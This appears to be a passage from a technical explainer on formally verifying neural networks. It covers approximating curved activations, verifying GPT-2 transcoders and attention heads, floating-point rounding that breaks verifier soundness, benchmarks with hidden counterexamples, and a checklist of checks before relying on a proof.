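One way to approximate a sigmoid is to divide the range from −8 to 8 into 16 intervals of length 1, join the sigmoid's values at the ends of each interval with straight lines, and keep the approximation constant beyond ±8. The error of a straight line over an interval of width w is at most w²/8 times the largest second derivative, which is about 0.096 for the sigmoid, so the error here is at most about 0.012. The approximation is a constant plus a weighted sum of 17 ReLUs, one for each kink. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many intervals.

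A specification that holds for the approximate network may fail for the original, because small errors can add up. If the next layer adds the outputs of 100 such units with weights of 0.5, an error of 0.012 in each can become 0.6. A safe encoding lets each unit's output vary by up to 0.012 on either side of the approximation, so any proof also covers the original network. A counterexample, however, may rely on outputs that the real sigmoid never produces. If it does not violate the specification on the original network, it remains undecided whether the specification holds.

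The same idea applies to whole blocks of a language model. Interpretability researchers train small networks called transcoders to imitate a transformer's multi-layer perceptron, the part of each block that processes tokens one at a time. The transcoders for GPT-2 use ReLU in place of the original's GELU. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, run the transcoder and the original perceptron on the same input, subtract one output from the other, and use a verifier to bound the difference over a set of activations that covers synonyms of the words in a sentence. They do the same for sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features.

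The errors are large. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the typical verified error was below 1 in every coordinate, but replacing words with synonyms can change GPT-2's own activations by about as much. Errors were larger at later layers, and generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders. The verifier's imprecision does not fully explain this, since attacks found large errors too. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to reduce the verified error cut the bound by about 90%.

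### Changing the network

A developer who controls training can avoid some curved layers. The VNN-COMP vision transformers, for example, were designed without layer normalisation. If a developer trains and deploys a network with hard sigmoids instead of sigmoids, the proof needs no allowance for approximation error, because it is about the deployed network itself.

Layer normalisation can also be removed after training. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed it from a model the size of GPT-2, and the model's loss on web text rose by only 0.0087. This means the model gave the correct next word or word fragment about 0.9% less probability on average. The model already used leaky ReLU instead of GELU, and sparsemax instead of softmax. Sparsemax also turns scores into weights that sum to 1, but it is piecewise linear. For two scores, it gives the first token the weight (z₁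 − z₂ + 1)/2, clipped to between 0 and 1.

Even this model is not piecewise linear, because it still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Somani went further and replaced the attention heads needed for a task with short programs. A solver could then check claims about how small models close quotation marks and brackets. At GPT-2 scale, the quotation-mark version needed only three connections between components. For brackets, Somani could not extract a smaller circuit from the model, because reproducing its behaviour exactly took all 144 heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify" rather than find it inside an existing model.

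A different architecture can also make the bounds more useful without making the network piecewise linear. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a stored state. Interval bounds can grow at every step even if the update is linear. In one example, an input of size at most ε never moves the state further than 4.7ε from zero, but the interval bound is about 93ε after 20 steps and grows by a fifth with each further step. The bound grows because the update rotates the state, and an axis-aligned box that contains a rotated box has to be larger.

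Mamba, a widely used alternative to the transformer, multiplies each number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1 and never mixes the numbers, so this growth doesn't occur. Xie and Alanwar use this to certify small two-layer models for texts of any length made from repeated, perturbed copies of a passage. Mamba's SiLU, RMSNorm and products are still curved, and the bounds lose precision there. When trained for these certificates, two of three Mamba models fell below 78% accuracy, whereas simpler recurrent models stayed above 80%.

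### Freezing the curved parts at one input

If we run a transformer on one input, record its attention weights and normalisation scales, and treat them as constants, the attention and normalisation layers become affine. Freezing each activation's ratio of output to input makes the other curved layers affine too. The whole network is then an affine map that gives exactly the same output as the original network for that input, and we can use it to trace how much each token contributed.

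The frozen map is not exact in any region, unlike the local formula of a ReLU network, which it resembles. Take the attention layer from earlier whose first token gives the output t · sigmoid(t²). At t = 1 the attention weight is 0.731, so the frozen map is 0.731t. At t = 2 it gives 1.46, while the true output is 1.96. Its slope is wrong even at t = 1, where it is 0.731 instead of 1.12, because raising t also raises the attention weight, which the frozen map holds constant.

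| | Lowest output for t from 0.9 to 1.1 | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen map | 0.658 | 0.804 |
| True function | 0.623 | 0.847 |

A "proof" from the frozen map that the output stays below 0.81 would be wrong. A valid proof would first have to bound the weight, which here ranges from 0.692 to 0.770, and freezing was supposed to avoid that problem. Freezing the scale in a normalisation layer causes the same difficulty. RMSNorm gives (3, 4) and (6, 8) the same output, but a scale frozen at (3, 4) makes the output for (6, 8) twice as large as it should be.

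Zhang and colleagues studied two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that earlier research had found attend to repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, the first head gave the expected token the most attention in all 60 and the second in 36. When every number in the tokens' vectors could change by up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify that the first head's most-attended token would stay the same in all 60 sentences, but they could certify this for the second head in only one. A missing certificate doesn't prove that the attention would shift, but inspecting the original inputs gave no sign of such a gap. The certificates don't cover replacing even a single word, because changes two to four times as large are still only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

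### What exactness is lost

Splitting on ReLUs eventually leaves only linear programs. A curved layer can still be curved in a case after any number of splits, so a proof depends on the bounds becoming tight enough. If the input set is a box, the worst output is strictly within the limit, and the bounds tighten as the cases shrink, repeated splitting will eventually prove the specification. If the worst output equals the limit, splitting may never finish.

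Whether another method could always give an exact answer depends on the type of curve. Alfred Tarski proved in the mid-twentieth century that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logic. This covers products of activations, squared ReLUs and RMSNorm, but the algorithms are far too slow for networks of any useful size. Tarski also asked whether an algorithm could still decide every statement if the exponential function were allowed.

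*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that Tarski's question is equivalent to whether an algorithm can verify every network with certain smooth activations, including sigmoid and tanh. Tarski's question was still open when the paper was published. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials in number theory, is true.

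This equivalence concerns a single algorithm that always gives the exact answer, even when the output only just touches the limit. A verifier can still settle every case for a sigmoid network on a bounded input set by refining the bounds, provided it may return either answer when the worst output is within, say, 0.000001 of the limit.

### How large the verified networks are

In VNN-COMP 2026, properties were proved for VGG-16, which has about two thousand times as many parameters as the competition's vision transformers. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, and some of the VGG-16 specifications change just one pixel, but the specifications alone can't easily explain such a large difference.

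Memory limits the size of the networks that can be analyzed, whether their layers are piecewise linear or curved. Standard programs that propagate linear bounds keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) spreads them over several GPUs with techniques used to train large models. This lets larger networks fit in memory but doesn't tighten the bounds.

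Zhang and colleagues report end-to-end results for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, but these are strong tests rather than proofs. Proofs would put transformers level with VGG-16, but only the first-layer results rest entirely on proven bounds. For deeper layers, they replace the network with a linear approximation around one input and add an allowance for the error. A proven allowance exists, but they normally estimate it from samples and, for GPT-2, double the estimate. On a four-layer test model, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven allowance. They call all their certificates sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 attempts, but a sample can miss the worst input.

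Ladner and Althoff work on one layer at a time, because verifiers cannot yet handle a complete language model and the bounds often become too loose as they pass through the layers. They propose joining the layers by showing that everything one block can output lies inside the set of inputs verified for the next. The verified sets are still too small for this, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 they would need to be about five times as large.

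## Real-number proofs and floating-point programs

Every proof described so far is about a function of real numbers. A computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. The program is therefore only approximately piecewise linear, and a property proved for the function may not hold for the program.

### Rounding and the order of addition

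Many networks run in float32, a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart, so the result of a three-term sum can depend on the order of the steps:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, because the first step rounds back to 100,000,000.
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

This sum is also a dot product, with weights 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 and every input equal to 1. Suppose a program adds the terms from left to right while we raise the second input from 0 and keep the others at 1. It returns 0 until the second input passes 4, then jumps to 8. The program's output rises in steps, although the exact function is a straight line. Ordinary weights give much smaller steps.

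Software orders additions for speed, and the order can vary with the library, the processor or the batch size. *TAO* (2025) also lists scheduling as a cause of variation, so the same machine may give slightly different outputs for the same input on different runs.

Folding batch normalisation changes the rounding too. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and a unit has weight 1.23, input 3 and normalisation scale 1.11. Without folding, it computes 1.23 × 3 = 3.69, then 3.69 × 1.11 ≈ 4.10. With folding, the weight becomes 1.23 × 1.11 ≈ 1.37, and the output is 1.37 × 3 = 4.11. The exact answer is 4.0959. In float32 the same effect appears around the seventh digit.

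ReLU and max pooling add no rounding of their own, because they return either zero or one of their inputs. The errors come from the affine layers, and they have a known limit. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard result for a dot product of n terms. Apart from a negligible amount for numbers very close to zero, the error is at most

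((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the absolute values of the terms),

whatever the order of addition. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation.

| Format | u | (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 for n = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| float32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.000047 |
| float16 | 0.00049 | 0.47 |

The limit depends on the size of the terms, not the size of the result, so the error can be large relative to the result when large terms cancel. In the three-term sum, the absolute values add up to about 200 million, so the limit allows an error of 36 in a result of 1.

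In the running example, the terms of z₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 have absolute values of at most 4, 2 and 1. The float32 error is therefore at most 3 × 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ × 7, or about 0.0000013, and the error bound for z₂ is smaller. The proof that the exact output never exceeds 3 guarantees that the folded float32 program never exceeds 3.0000013. In float16, it guarantees only a maximum of about 3.01.

### Soundness in theory and in practice

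*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the real-number function, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of every output the deployed program can produce.

Verifiers also compute in floating point. Some round lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the exact value always lies between them, but this does not make them practically sound. If a verifier evaluates the three-term sum by subtracting first, both steps are exact and its lower and upper bounds are both 1, but a program that adds the 1 first returns 0. Using more digits in the verifier does not help, because the exact value is still 1.

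If the program always adds in one known order, a verifier can add in that order with the same precision and rounding, and its bounds will contain the program's results. If the order varies, the bounds must include the lowest and highest results that any order can produce. Sorting the terms by size does not always find these extremes, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

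Researchers tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They altered a digit classifier so that its answers changed with the precision or the order of addition. One version was 98.11% accurate on a graphics processor with a batch size of 10, and 0.11% accurate with a batch size of 1. Every verifier missed the change in at least two of the altered networks. In one of these, the answers changed only at a different precision from the one the verifier used. In the other, they changed only under rare orders of addition, which occurred in none of the eight environments tested.

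These failures rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often ordinary networks fail, because the weights were designed to cause them. They matter most when a network comes from an untrusted source. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to find violations of properties that two verifiers had proved.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

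Murray's work on Lipschitz certificates gives a better idea of the risk for ordinary networks. These certificates use an upper bound L on how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input moves. If the gap is 2, L is 5 and the input can move by at most 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change. This check is quick but incomplete, since L is usually larger than necessary.

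Murray searched for errors in certificates that assume exact arithmetic, using three normally trained image classifiers. In float32, the search found false certificates only at tiny permitted distances, from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, and none for the test images at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. With the altered weights, the search refuted 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the three networks' certificates at the standard distances.

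The remedy is to subtract an allowance for rounding, both at the original input and at every input within the permitted distance. With an allowance of 0.6, the example above would fail, because 2 − 1.5 − 0.6 is negative. Running the network in float64 as well, and measuring how far the float32 values differ, gives a smaller allowance that is still valid. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for six ReLU networks:

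| Data | Exact arithmetic | float32, calculated allowance | float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

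The calculated allowance for rounding error averaged 8% of the amount already subtracted for changes to the input in the 62-class network, and 109% in the CIFAR-10 network. The two networks have the same hidden layers, but the percentage is higher for CIFAR-10 because its inputs are much larger relative to the permitted distance, and rounding errors grow with the input. The allowance removed no certificates in float64, but in float16 the method certified nothing.

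Murray checked the theory in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The theory does not yet account for the extra rounding in an unfolded batch normalisation layer, so for this method one should fold the layer first and deploy the folded network.

Some general verifiers also allow for rounding, but they may prove far fewer images robust as a result. Murray ran the graphics-processor version of DeepPoly on the five image networks. In float32, it proved 90.46% of MNIST digits correct and robust, but at most 0.02% of the images for each of the other four networks. In float64, the figures for those four ranged from 41% to 74%. Murray classes DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point execution, yet both failed some of the tests by Szász and colleagues, so the claim may not hold for every precision and order of addition. PyRAT's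 developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU.

### Verifying the program's code

Another approach is to verify the C code that runs the network. Software verifiers account for the number formats and order of operations the code uses, which an ONNX file does not fully specify.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such tools can catch. The SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.9374999 at 15.000003.

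One study tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The programs include 86 tests of individual layers, half with a true property and half with a false one. On average, the tools answered 11% of all the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them the code of the mathematical functions that the programs call made little difference. Code verification checks the floating-point program that actually runs, but it cannot yet replace real-number verification for networks of practical size.

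### Checking a counterexample

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof because one can run the network on it, but rounding still matters close to a limit. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the specification's constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem and that two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the running example, no input in the unit square gives an output above the limit of 3, but the input (1.00001, 0), which lies just outside the square, gives 3.00004.

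In VNN-COMP 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ran the network on that input, using a CPU and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and compared the output with the original limits. If the output missed a required condition by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample went into a separate category. It earned full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that had proved the property. Using a fixed version makes the check repeatable, though another program might give a different result in a borderline case.

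### Hidden counterexamples

Bugs in a verifier can also produce false proofs, and they are hard to notice when nobody can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer set, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in that set, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the competition could not test this.

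Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, address this by building networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then ran strong attacks and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks missed, which left 206 across 26 networks. In two networks, they measured how far the counterexamples lay from the nearest correctly classified input. The average distance, measured as the largest change to any single input value, was about 0.00026 in one network and 0.00073 in the other.

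The benchmark exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two shared a library that handled average pooling as if windows never overlapped or left gaps, so it computed wrong bounds without warning when the step between windows differed from their width. Average pooling is affine and among the simplest layers to analyse, so even simple layers can be implemented incorrectly. The developers fixed this bug, but the cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown.

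Every SoundnessBench problem in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) treats any claimed proof as a likely sign of a bug. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench had 60 problems. On it, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and received its only penalty of the competition. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT received none.

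### Checks before relying on a proof

1. **Use the same file.** Compare a checksum of the file that the verifier read with one of the file in use. If the deployment software later folds layers or rounds weights to a smaller format, verify the converted network instead.
2. **Use the same inference mode.** Confirm that batch normalisation uses the same stored statistics in both places, and compare the outputs for a few inputs.
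3. **Use the same precision.** A file that stores float32 weights does not settle this, because some hardware settings multiply them at lower precision. A rounding allowance for float32 does not cover float16.
4. **Leave a margin larger than the rounding error.** Calculate a limit on the error and prove a correspondingly stricter specification. For a classifier, the winning score must lead by more than the combined errors of the two scores. Comparing float32 and float64 outputs on sample inputs gives a useful estimate of the error, but not a limit that holds for every input.

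In the running example, a limit of 3.001 leaves enough room for the float32 error of 0.0000013 many times over. If the limit is exactly 3, any error could exceed it, so the general error bound is insufficient to prove that the program's output stays within it.
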